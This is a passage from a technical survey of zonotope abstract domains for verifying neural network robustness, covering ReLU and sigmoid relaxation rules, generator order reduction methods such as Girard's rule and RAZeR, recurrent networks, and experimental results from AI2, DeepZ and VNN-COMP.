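which is negative for every unstable ReLU. The range of y is [λl, u], whereas a box would give [0, u]. For inputs in [−1, 1], DeepZ allows outputs down to −0.5. The lower bound can never fall below −u or below l, so the damage is small when the input range barely crosses zero in either direction. Albarghouthi calls the box and the parallelogram incomparable, since each excludes points that the other contains.

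A verifier that has separate interval bounds for x can use them to narrow [l, u] before applying the rule. Jordan and colleagues do this, and the narrower interval always gives a smaller error term μ. The resulting zonotope does not always lie strictly inside DeepZ's, although they state that it does. For example, the affine form of x may range over [−2, 1] while a box analysis shows that x is at least −1. DeepZ's rule on [−2, 1] has slope 1/3 and gives y the range [−2/3, 1]. On [−1, 1] the slope is 1/2, and because the form of x still extends down to −2, the form of y extends down to −1. The verifier has to keep the box bounds alongside the zonotope to benefit fully from the narrower interval.

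The triangle is tighter at each neuron, but using it in full requires linear programming. A well-known shortcut by Kolter and Wong bounds the neurons through the dual of the linear program built from the triangles, using a lower line parallel to each triangle's upper edge. Jordan and colleagues prove that the box this procedure computes at each layer is exactly the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope. The zonotope also records how the neurons vary together.

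Gehr and colleagues' example is a case where the older method does better. With x₁ in [−2, 2], DeepZ's rule has λ = μ = 0.5 and gives

y₁ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ − 0.25ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

Its range is [−1, 2], the same as after AI2's split. But the second output minus the first is now 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.5ε₄, which can fall to −0.5, so DeepZ cannot prove the property that AI2 proved. The triangle also has a minimum of −0.5, so it fails too. DeepZ and the triangle enclose only the relation between x₁ and y₁, while the split accounts for which values of x₂ occur with them. On a real network with 610 hidden units, however, Singh and colleagues found DeepZ faster and considerably more precise than AI2.

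### A network with two hidden neurons

The small network from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, this time with its ReLUs included, is simple enough to compute by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

Since z₁ is never negative, the output equals x₁ + x₂ when x₁ ≤ x₂ and 2x₁ otherwise. It is 0 when both inputs are 0 and never exceeds 2, so its true range is [0, 2].

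A box analysis gives z₁ the range [0, 2] and z₂ the range [−1, 1]. The ReLUs turn these into [0, 2] and [0, 1], and adding them gives [0, 3]. The output can't actually reach 3, because that would need both z₁ = 2, which requires both inputs to be 1, and z₂ = 1, which requires x₂ to be 0.

With ε₁ and ε₂ as the noise symbols of x₁ and x₂, the hidden neurons have the same affine forms as before:

z₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
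z₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

The lower bound of z₁ is exactly 0, so its ReLU is stable and its form stays as it is. The ReLU of z₂ is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the rule gives

ReLU(z₂) → 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

Adding this to z₁ gives the output form

1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1.25, so the output lies in [0, 2.5]. This bound proves that the output stays below 2.75, which the box bound does not. The output also stays below 2.25, but neither bound is tight enough to prove it.

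The lower bound is exact even though the affine form of ReLU(z₂) extends down to −0.5, a value ReLU cannot output. The form reaches −0.5 only when ε₁ = −1 and ε₂ = 1, which means x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. For this input z₁ is 1, so the sum is 0.5. Because the forms of z₁ and ReLU(z₂) share symbols, the negative value cannot coincide with the smallest value of z₁.

The excess in the upper bound arises when both inputs are 1. Then z₂ is 0 and the true output is 2, but the parallelogram allows ReLU(z₂) to be as high as 0.5. The triangle has the same upper edge, so it gives the same bound of 2.5. To tighten the bound, the verifier would have to split the input set or analyze several neurons together.

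### Four rules from DiffAI

DiffAI trains networks so that an abstract analysis can later prove them robust. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) gives it four ReLU transformers, which trade precision against efficiency in different ways. All four handle each neuron separately and avoid meets and joins. DiffAI stores the error as an independent interval for the neuron, which for a single ReLU has the same effect as a new noise symbol. The four rules for an unstable ReLU are as follows.

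zBox discards the dependence on x and keeps only the range [0, u]:

y = u/2 + (u/2)·ε_new.

zDiag keeps x with slope 1 and adds an error large enough to lift the negative values to zero:

y = x − l/2 − (l/2)·ε_new.

zSwitch applies whichever of zBox and zDiag has the smaller parallelogram. Their areas are u(u − l) and −l(u − l), so it uses zBox when the range is mostly negative and zDiag when it is mostly positive.

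zSmooth takes a weighted average of the two, with weight −l/(u − l) on zBox and u/(u − l) on zDiag. It is sound because, for any given x, the true output lies in the interval that each of them allows, and so in the average of those intervals. In DeepZ's notation, the result is

y = λx + 2μ + 2μ·ε_new.

The slope is the same as DeepZ's, but the error is twice as large. The table shows the rules applied to x = ε₁, whose range is [−1, 1], and also gives the areas for the range [−1, 3].

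| Rule | Form of y for x = ε₁ | Range of y | Area on [−1, 1] | Area on [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zBox | 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ | [0, 1] | 2 | 12 |
| zDiag | 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ | [−1, 2] | 2 | 4 |
| zSwitch | zBox or zDiag (a tie) | [0, 1] or [−1, 2] | 2 | 4 |
| zSmooth | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ | [−0.5, 1.5] | 2 | 6 |
| DeepZ | 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ | [−0.5, 1] | 1 | 3 |

zSmooth never has a smaller area than zSwitch, so its advantage must lie elsewhere. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which move l and u slightly each time. Under zSwitch, the form of y jumps from one rule to the other when u passes −l, and the computed bounds can jump with it. zBox jumps when l reaches 0, where the neuron becomes stable and suddenly regains its full dependence on x. zSmooth changes continuously in all of these places, which suits an optimiser that follows gradients. DeepZ's rule is also continuous, and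 for every x it allows only the lower half of the interval that zSmooth allows.

In the two-neuron network, all four DiffAI rules give the output range [0, 3], no better than the box. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* gives the same range because its worked example has the same error term as zSmooth for the unstable neuron, 0.5 + 0.5ε₃. DeepZ's smaller term, 0.25 + 0.25ε₃, is also sound and lowers the upper bound to 2.5.

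### Choosing slopes for the output

DeepZ picks the slope that fits the graph of one ReLU most closely, but a proof depends on the bounds at the output, which depend on how later layers use y. Suppose a skip connection carries x forward and a later layer computes y − tx, for some t between 0 and 1. With slope λ = t, the verifier encloses y between tx and tx + h. Subtracting tx leaves [0, h], which is the exact range of max(0, x) − tx by the definition of h. Any other slope leaves a multiple of x in the result and gives a negative lower bound, so every slope from 0 to 1 is the best choice for some network.

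For a concrete case, take x = ε₁ and t = 0.8. The true range of y − 0.8x is [0, 0.8]. DeepZ's form gives

0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.8ε₁ = 0.25 − 0.3ε₁ + 0.25ε₂,

which lies in [−0.3, 0.8]. With λ = 0.8, the area of the parallelogram grows from 1 to 1.6, but the output range becomes exact. When t = 0, the output is the ReLU itself, and zBox is exact. When t = 1, zDiag is.

The triangle has the same gap between local and global precision. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) calls it the optimal convex relaxation for ReLU, but stresses that "optimal" refers to a single activation step, not to the verification problem for the whole network.

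Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a verifier can search for slopes that tighten the output bound. It computes the bound with initial slopes, finds how the bound depends on each slope, adjusts the slopes to tighten it, and repeats. In the example with t = 0.8, the lower bound of the output is −|λ − 0.8|, so starting from 0.5, each step raises λ until it reaches 0.8. If the search stops early or ends at poor slopes, the bound is looser than necessary but still correct. Each step requires one more pass through the network.

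In a deep network, changing the slope of an early ReLU changes the ranges [l, u] of later neurons, and these ranges determine which later ReLUs are unstable and how much error they add. A slope that tightens the bounds on one output may loosen the bounds on another. For a ten-label classifier, the verifier can search for separate slopes for each of the nine score differences or use one set for all of them.

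α-CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, builds on CROWN and does not use zonotopes. CROWN bounds each neuron by two lines and substitutes these bounds backwards from the output to the input. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that CROWN picks its slopes by a fixed heuristic, and a poor choice at one layer loosens the bounds at every later one. α-CROWN gives each unstable neuron an adjustable slope α, starting from CROWN's heuristic values. After each gradient step, it moves any α outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. It then computes the bounds in a last backward pass with the final slopes.

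The two lines in CROWN do not have to be parallel. The slope α of the lower line y = αx can change while the upper line stays on the triangle's upper edge. In a zonotope, both lines must have the same slope, so adjusting the lower one also moves the upper one, often away from the triangle. On the range [−1, 3], for example, CROWN can enclose an area of 2 by using the triangle's upper edge and the lower line y = x, while the smallest parallelogram has area 3. Zonotopes have the advantage that their forward pass produces the forms of all neurons in a layer together, while CROWN has to work backwards through the network again to bound the neurons of each layer.

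Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, extend the search to almost any activation function f. For a given slope m, they shift the line mx upwards by the largest value of f(x) − mx on [l, u] to get a valid upper bound. Shifting by the smallest value gives a lower bound. These bounds are valid for every slope the optimiser tries, so the search needs no separate soundness check. They note that least-area relaxations are optimal only locally and may not give the tightest output bound. To prove several properties at once, their method optimises the sum of the violations.

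Kern and colleagues choose the upper and lower slopes separately, as CROWN does. Using one slope for both shifts turns the method into a zonotope rule. For ReLU, this is DeepZ's derivation without its last step, minimising the area.

### Sigmoid and tanh

A zonotope can also enclose the smooth S-shaped curves of sigmoid and tanh between parallel lines. Singh and colleagues require the range of y to be exactly [f(l), f(u)]. Under this condition, the smallest parallelogram has slope λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)), with its lower line through the left end of the curve and its upper line through the right end. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* uses the slope of the chord, (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l), and then computes the curve's greatest distance above and below the chord. For tanh on [−1, 1], the first rule has slope 0.42 and a vertical gap of 0.68 between the lines, and the second has slope 0.76 and a gap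 of 0.16. However, the second rule lets y range over about ±0.84, and the true range is ±0.76. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) proves that, for S-shaped functions, the approximation error of its own linear enclosure is never larger than that of Singh and colleagues' rule. As with ReLU, the rule with the tighter parallelogram can give a looser range for the neuron, and the layers that follow determine which rule gives the better output bound.

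## How many noise symbols does the analysis create, and how can their number be reduced?

On a ReLU network, DeepZ creates one noise symbol for each uncertain input and each unstable ReLU, and it never removes one. At any layer the number of symbols is therefore

p = (number of uncertain inputs) + (number of unstable ReLUs so far).

Sigmoid and tanh networks need more noise symbols. These functions curve everywhere, so the rules of Singh and colleagues add a symbol at every neuron whose range is wider than a single point, which is almost every neuron in practice.

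### The size of the generator matrix

With n neurons and p noise symbols, the generator matrix G has np entries. A fully connected layer with m outputs multiplies G by an m × n weight matrix, which takes mnp multiplications and produces a matrix with mp entries. A convolutional layer takes mkp multiplications, because each output depends on only a small number k of inputs. In both cases, time and memory grow in proportion to p.

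The matrix can be large from the first layer on. ConvSuper, the largest network that Singh and colleagues tested, classifies 28 × 28 images of digits. Its first layer applies 32 filters of size 3 × 3, each in 26 × 26 positions, so it has 21,632 neurons. If every pixel can vary, G has

784 × 21,632 = 16,959,488

entries, about 17 million, before any ReLU has added a symbol. As 64-bit numbers they take up 136 megabytes, and DeepZ needs twice as much because it stores each coefficient as an interval to allow for rounding errors. Each of these neurons depends on only nine pixels, so all but about 195,000 entries are zero, and a verifier could save memory by storing only the others. The saving shrinks in later layers, where each neuron depends on more of the image.

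ConvSuper's second layer has 16,928 neurons. If a tenth of the ReLUs in the first layer are unstable, the second layer has 2,947 symbols and a matrix with about 50 million entries. If all are unstable, it has 22,416 symbols and the matrix has 379 million entries.

DeepZ therefore slows down as the input region widens. Let v be the value of a first-layer neuron on the original image and w its weights. If every pixel can change by up to δ, the neuron ranges over v ± δΣ|wᵢ|, so its ReLU is unstable when |v| < δΣ|wᵢ|. Raising δ can make a stable neuron in this layer unstable, but cannot make an unstable one stable. In later layers, the ranges widen because the inputs vary more and the additional unstable neurons add errors. On a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units, Singh and colleagues measured average times of 5 seconds per image at δ = 0.1, 7 seconds at 0.2 and 17 seconds at 0.3.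 For sigmoid and tanh networks, the time barely depended on δ, since nearly every neuron adds a symbol however small the region is.

For some networks, the verifier can avoid building the largest matrix. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses networks that researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a more interpretable form. These networks have one very wide hidden layer. The network for GPT-2 has 768 inputs and 24,576 hidden neurons. Using one noise symbol for each input and each hidden neuron would produce a matrix with 623 million entries.

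The paper's shortcut relies on the input set being a box, so that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every hidden neuron. These ranges determine the slope and the error of each activation. The verifier multiplies the second weight matrix, the slopes and the first weight matrix into a single 768 × 768 matrix from inputs to outputs. It encloses the activation errors in a box at the output, which loses no precision because the property limits each output separately. The shortcut reduces time and memory by a factor of roughly 24,576/768 = 32. It does not work when several nonlinear layers follow one another.

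### Enclosing small generators in a box

A more general remedy is order reduction, which replaces a zonotope by a larger one with fewer generators. It trades precision for speed, as Albarghouthi notes. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators per dimension, p/n. The best-known rule, which Antoine Girard introduced in 2005 for control systems, brings the order down to a chosen value ρ in four steps:

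1. Rank the generators by importance, for instance by length.
2. Keep the first (ρ − 1)n of them.
3. For each coordinate, add up the absolute values of the entries in the remaining generators.
4. Replace the remaining generators by n new ones, one along each axis, with these sums as their lengths.

The new generators form a box that contains everything the old ones could contribute, so the new zonotope contains the original.

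Suppose a zonotope in the plane, centred at the origin, has the generators (4, 0), (0, 3), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.2), and the verifier keeps the first two and replaces the other three with a box. The absolute values of those three generators' coordinates sum to 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.6 in the second, so the box has the generators (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6). These happen to be parallel to the two kept generators, so the verifier can add them to those, leaving only (4.4, 0) and (0, 3.6).

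The range of each coordinate is the same as before. Its radius, meaning half its width, is 4.4 for x₁ and 3.6 for x₂. A later layer that combines the coordinates gets a looser result, however. The radius of x₁ − x₂ was

4 + 3 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 7.8,

and it is now 4.4 + 3.6 = 8.0. The whole increase comes from (0.2, 0.1), whose entries used to cancel partly in the subtraction. In x₁ + x₂ the other two small generators used to cancel partly, and the radius grows from 7.6 to 8.0.

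### Boxing and absorbing

The example ended by lengthening generators that were already there. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, call this absorbing, as opposed to boxing, which adds new generators along the axes. The absorbing rule they describe comes from a 2016 paper by Joseph Scott and others on control systems. It picks n generators g₁*, …, gₙ* that form a basis and writes each surplus generator as a combination of them:

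g = v₁g₁* + … + vₙgₙ*.

It then multiplies each gᵢ* by 1 plus the sum of |vᵢ| over all surplus generators. In the example these sums are 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 and 3 × 1.2 = 3.6.

Boxing and absorbing give different results when the basis does not lie along the axes. Suppose the basis consists of (4, 0) and (4, 1). Absorbing the generator (0.8, 0.2) loses nothing because it is parallel to (4, 1), while boxing splits it into (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.2). Boxing the generator (0, 0.5) loses nothing, but absorbing it makes both basis generators grow by half, since it equals −0.5 · (4, 0) + 0.5 · (4, 1). The radius of x₁ then rises from 8 to 12.

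Absorbing also changes the meaning of a noise symbol, which matters in residual networks. In the first example, let ε₁ be the symbol of (4, 0), and suppose the network has stored h = 4.4ε₁ for a skip connection. After absorption, the form of x₁ is also 4.4ε₁, so subtracting h would give 0, although x₁ − h can be as large as 0.8. To stay sound, the verifier has to give the lengthened generator a fresh symbol, but then nothing cancels and the difference ranges over [−8.8, 8.8]. Boxing keeps the meaning of ε₁ and gives x₁ = 4ε₁ + 0.4η with a new symbol η, so x₁ − h lies in [−0.8, 0.8], which is exact.

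### Choosing which generators to replace

Most reduction rules come from control theory, where an analysis follows the possible states of a physical system through many time steps and adds generators at each one. The rules differ in how they rank generators and how they enclose the surplus. Girard's original rule scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest absolute entry. This score is zero for a generator along an axis, which a box encloses without loss. Combastel's 2003 rule boxes the generators with the smallest Euclidean length. Later papers sometimes mix the two rules. For example, *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives Girard's rule with Euclidean length as the score.

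A box along the coordinate axes is larger than necessary when the surplus generators share a diagonal direction. The generators (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) together span only a line segment, but the smallest such box around it is a square of area 9. A box aligned with the diagonal would be the segment itself. Krsmanović and colleagues take a rule based on this idea from a 2017 survey by Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, *Methods for order reduction of zonotopes*. The rule uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the generators extend furthest, and aligns the box with them. *Orthogonal Transformations* proves that these axes minimise a computable upper bound on the volume of the added box. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), which encloses the weights of all machine learning models that uncertain training data could produce, limits the growth of its zonotopes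 with boxes along either the coordinate axes or the principal component axes.

Sadraddini and Tedrake, in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019), instead treat reduction as an optimisation problem. They search for a zonotope with a given number of generators that contains the original. They minimise an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance, which here measures how far the new zonotope extends beyond the original.

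The choice of reduction rule may matter little for a single reduction. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compared several rules on a pendulum that can hit a wall. Girard's rule, Combastel's rule and the principal-component rule gave the same volume errors, 0.673% on average and 1.995% at most. The paper concludes that the errors depended mainly on the geometry of the sets.

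### RAZeR

Larger differences appear when the analysis reduces a zonotope again and again, because each step magnifies the errors of earlier ones. RAZeR, the method of Krsmanović and colleagues, therefore takes into account the linear map M that the analysis will apply next. Boxing a generator g increases the sum of the coordinate radii after M by

‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁,

where |M| and |g| hold the absolute values of the entries. If M computes x₁ − x₂, the cost is 0.2 for (0.2, 0.1) and 0 for each of the other two small generators in the example, which accounts for the growth from 7.8 to 8.0. If G* is the matrix of basis generators and g = G*v, absorbing g costs

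‖|MG*||v|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁.

RAZeR absorbs each surplus generator for which this second quantity is lower, then applies Girard's rule to any generators that still exceed the allowed order. A poor prediction of M can make the result looser but never unsound, because boxing and absorbing both enclose the original zonotope for any M.

The idea of looking ahead comes from *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), a method for monitoring systems while they run. At each step, it predicts the effects of possible sequences of future reductions and applies the first rule in the best sequence. RAZeR looks only one step ahead but decides for each generator separately. In the tests, RAZeR was on average 5 times faster than the fastest predictive controller and 100 times faster than one that looked further ahead.

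Krsmanović and colleagues ran eleven simulated nonlinear systems at maximum orders of 3, 5, 10 and 20, for a total of 44 runs per rule. In some runs, the zonotope grew so fast that the analysis failed.

| Rule | Treatment of surplus generators | Runs completed, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| RAZeR | Boxes or absorbs each one | 44 |
| Girard | Boxes along the coordinate axes | 43 |
| Combastel | Boxes the shortest along the coordinate axes | 39 |
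| Principal components | Boxes along the generators' main directions | 18 |
| Scott | Absorbs into a basis | 9 |

RAZeR matched or beat the best of the four older rules in 82% of cases, and a user could not know in advance which of those rules would be best. It took about 10% longer on average. The gains varied by benchmark. At order 3 on ROES, its final enclosure had size 8.63, compared with 24.8 for Girard's rule, the only older rule that finished. On LOVO, RAZeR and Girard's rule were equal. On JET, RAZeR's enclosure was almost six times as large as that of Scott's rule, which the paper attributes to inaccurate predictions of the next map.

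Krsmanović and colleagues name neural networks as a possible application but did not test any. Neural networks would remove one difficulty, because the map that follows a ReLU layer is the next weight matrix, which the verifier knows exactly. At the output, they suggest choosing M from the property's inequalities, so that the reduction adds as little error as possible in the directions that matter for the proof.

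### Why wide layers are harder to reduce

Unlike the control systems in these tests, which have few coordinates and accumulate many generators, a wide network layer has many neurons and few generators. ConvSuper's first layer has 784 generators for 21,632 neurons, an order of about 0.04. Girard's box alone needs a generator for every neuron, so his rule cannot reduce the number of generators there. Even if every first-layer ReLU is unstable, the order in the second layer is only about 1.3. Storing the box as one number per neuron, as *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) does, takes little space, but the next affine layer mixes the box's coordinates.

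Order reduction suits small networks that run many times in succession. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) tested networks that predict the next state of a physical system. The analysis reduced the output zonotope of each time step to order 20 by Girard's rule and used the result as the input set of the next step. The enclosures diverged, so the paper tested whether the reduction was the cause, using eight-layer networks for a system of tanks and a pendulum. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure after 20 steps about ten times smaller, but going from 100 to 200 changed little. The reduction therefore caused much of the excess size at order 20, while the excess remaining at order 100 must have come mostly from other sources, such as the approximation of the activation functions.

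### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state h after each, so a long text can mean thousands of steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a linear example in which the effect of reduction is easy to calculate. At each step the state (h₁, h₂) becomes

0.6 · (h₁ + h₂, h₂ − h₁) + x · (0.5, 0.5),

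where the input x lies between −δ and δ. The first term rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. The true state therefore never gets further than about 4.7δ from the origin, however long the sequence is.

A box analysis diverges on this example. If both coordinates have radius r, the next radius is 0.6(r + r) + 0.5δ = 1.2r + 0.5δ. Starting from zero, the radius after t steps is

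2.5δ(1.2ᵗ − 1),

which is about 13δ after 10 steps and 22,700δ after 50. The cause is the wrapping effect: a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, and the next step enlarges that box again.

An unreduced zonotope is exact because every step is affine, but it gains one generator at every step. After two steps its generators are (0.6δ, 0) and (0.5δ, 0.5δ), so the coordinates have radii 1.1δ and 0.5δ, while the box analysis gives 1.1δ for both. If the verifier instead reduces the zonotope to a box after each step, the analysis becomes equivalent to the box analysis and also diverges.

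Reducing the zonotope to a box only after every second step prevents this, because two updates in a row rotate the state by 90 degrees, which turns an upright box into another upright box. The verifier then gets the exact range of each coordinate at those steps, with a radius of at most about 3.04δ, and never holds more than four generators.

Xie and Alanwar also prove that, for a linear recurrence whose matrices are known exactly, a reduced zonotope gives every coordinate and every linear function of the state a range at most as wide as box analysis does. This holds whichever generators the verifier boxes, because boxing a generator leaves the coordinate radii unchanged and the next linear map widens them by no more than interval arithmetic would. The proof does not cover nonlinear steps.

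They then tested trained GRU and LSTM networks, two common nonlinear types, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They perturbed a single word and measured the largest perturbation for which the verifier could still prove the label. They kept a fixed number of symbols in each zonotope, from 256 to 16,384, and enclosed the rest in a box by a rule like Girard's. The reach in the table is a distance in words from the end of the text. It is the greatest tested distance up to which, for at least half of the reviews, the perturbation proved was at least a tenth as large as at the nearest tested position. The times are for computing one bound at distance 1,024, the longest tested.

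| Symbols kept | GRU reach | GRU time | LSTM reach | LSTM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 4.9 s | 16 | 5.5 s |
| 512 | 16 | 5.3 s | 16 | 5.8 s |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.7 s | 128 | 7.5 s |
| 2,048 | 128 | 9.5 s | 512 | 10.8 s |
| 4,096 | 512 | 17.9 s | 1,024 | 19.5 s |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 41.2 s | 1,024 | 37.2 s |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 48.0 s | 1,024 | 70.8 s |

A box analysis took about 0.4 seconds per bound and proved nothing at distances of 128 or more. More symbols therefore allowed proofs at longer distances, and the running time grew more slowly than the number of symbols. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and the comparison used about 50 reviews for each. It is an open question whether any fixed number of symbols would be enough for texts of every length.

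Boxes do much better on recurrent layers that never rotate the state. Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, multiplies each coordinate of its state by its own factor between 0 and 1. Given the ranges of these factors and of the inputs, a box analysis loses no precision from one step to the next. On a related model with fixed factors, zonotopes with 256 symbols proved robustness to much larger perturbations than boxes did for the last words of a review, but this advantage had mostly disappeared at distance 512 from the end. At that distance, zonotopes reached at least 99% of the box's perturbation size on only 28% to 52.5% of the reviews, depending on the training run. Xie and Alanwar attribute the shortfall to the zonotopes' approximations of nonlinear operations, which become loose for large perturbations.

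### Randomised and probabilistic reduction

A verifier needs the generators mostly to compute radii, which are sums of the form Σ|wᵀgⱼ|. A technique called ℓ₁ subspace embedding can find a smaller set of generators that keeps this sum nearly the same in every direction w. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses it in a randomised algorithm that approximates the largest norm of any point in a zonotope. For certain two-layer networks, that norm gives the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. The result is theoretical. The smaller zonotope may not contain the original, so a verifier would have to enlarge it slightly, and even then it would contain the original only with high probability.

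Kousik (2026), in *Zonotents*, defines a zonotent as a zonotope with a probability density over the states it contains, such as a Gaussian cut off at the boundary. Kousik uses the density to decide which parts of the zonotope to discard during order reduction, and proposes three forms. Outer reduction encloses the whole zonotope. Inner reduction stays inside it and discards at most a chosen share of the probability. Free reduction has the same limit on what it discards but may also include points outside the original. The method is intended for control, for example to bound the probability that a cup of water spills when a robot slides it quickly. A proof of local robustness must cover every permitted input, however improbable, so only the outer form would be sound for it.

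## How much have zonotope verifiers proved in experiments?

Gehr and colleagues ran the first large experiments with zonotopes on neural networks in 2018, when they tested AI2 on the brightening task. They took 10 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Combining each set of 10 images with 6 bounds δ between 0.001 and 0.085 gave 60 robustness properties per network.

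### AI2 with boxes and with zonotopes

The largest fully connected networks had nine layers of 200 neurons. On the MNIST network of this size, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. With boxes, it proved none for bounds above 0.005. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, it proved 25 properties with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. Gehr and colleagues gave no results for polyhedra, which took several days even on their smallest networks.

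The AI2 experiments also included one convolutional network each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger of which had about 53,000 neurons. AI2 took at most a minute and a half per property on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045, where boxes proved none. On CIFAR-10, zonotopes had a smaller advantage, and at the two largest bounds both shapes proved the same properties.

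Brightening is a fairly mild test. It doesn't change dark pixels, which make up most of a digit image. In the example of the handwritten 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels can change, and each can only get brighter, by at most 0.085. Local robustness at the same δ allows every pixel to get brighter or darker.

### Several zonotopes at once

When AI2 delays its joins and keeps several zonotopes, the enclosure is their union, which need not be convex. Suppose that two neurons receive the inputs x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, at most one of them is positive, so the possible pairs form an L made of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Two zonotopes can store these segments exactly. A single zonotope must contain the whole triangle between them because it is convex, and its area is at least twice the triangle's, as with DeepZ's parallelogram. For example,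 the unit square contains the triangle but also includes the impossible point (1, 1), where both neurons are active.

AI2 has to prove a property for every zonotope in the set, and its running time grows polynomially with the limit on the number of zonotopes. On the nine-layer MNIST network, a limit of 64 raised the number of proved properties from 43 to 45. The gain may have been larger, because Gehr and colleagues also write that the sets of up to 64 did better at each of the four largest bounds, which would require at least 47 proved properties. On the CIFAR-10 network, these sets proved more properties than single zonotopes at four of the six bounds.

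Gehr and colleagues compared this version with Reluplex, an exact solver that, given enough time, either proves a property or returns a counterexample. With an hour per property, the two tools proved roughly the same properties on MNIST networks of up to 600 neurons. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none, although Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the other properties. Without a time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved.

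### DeepZ on larger networks

Singh and colleagues gave their verifier, DeepZ, a harder test in the same year. They used the first 100 test images of each collection, allowed every pixel to change by up to δ, and set a limit of ten minutes per image. On a small MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ proved the same share of properties as the verifier Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast. The two were equally precise because Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines as DeepZ. Unlike DeepZ, Fast-Lin does not account for rounding errors.

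The results on the large networks were as follows.

| Images | Network | Hidden units | δ | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | Skip (residual) | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

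The bound for the photographs is far smaller than the bounds for the digits. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.006 is about one and a half levels and 0.1 is about 25.

Singh and colleagues trained every network in this table for provable robustness, using a system based on DiffAI, so the 97% depends on the training as much as on the verifier. They also tested networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. For a small CIFAR-10 convolutional network, DeepZ proved 75% of the properties at δ = 0.01 after DiffAI training and fewer after ordinary training. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 3,010 units, adversarial training made little difference.

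Gehr and colleagues had measured the effect of training more directly. They took the direction in which a standard attack changes an image and measured how far along it AI2 could still prove the label. The images along this direction form a line segment, which is a zonotope with a single noise symbol. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, the distance averaged 0.026 over 20 images. Two simpler defences raised it to 0.031 and 0.042, and adversarial training with a stronger, multi-step attack raised it to 0.209, eight times the original value. The low value for the ordinary network may reflect real adversarial examples nearby or loose zonotopes.

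### The VNN-COMP competitions

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is a group of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

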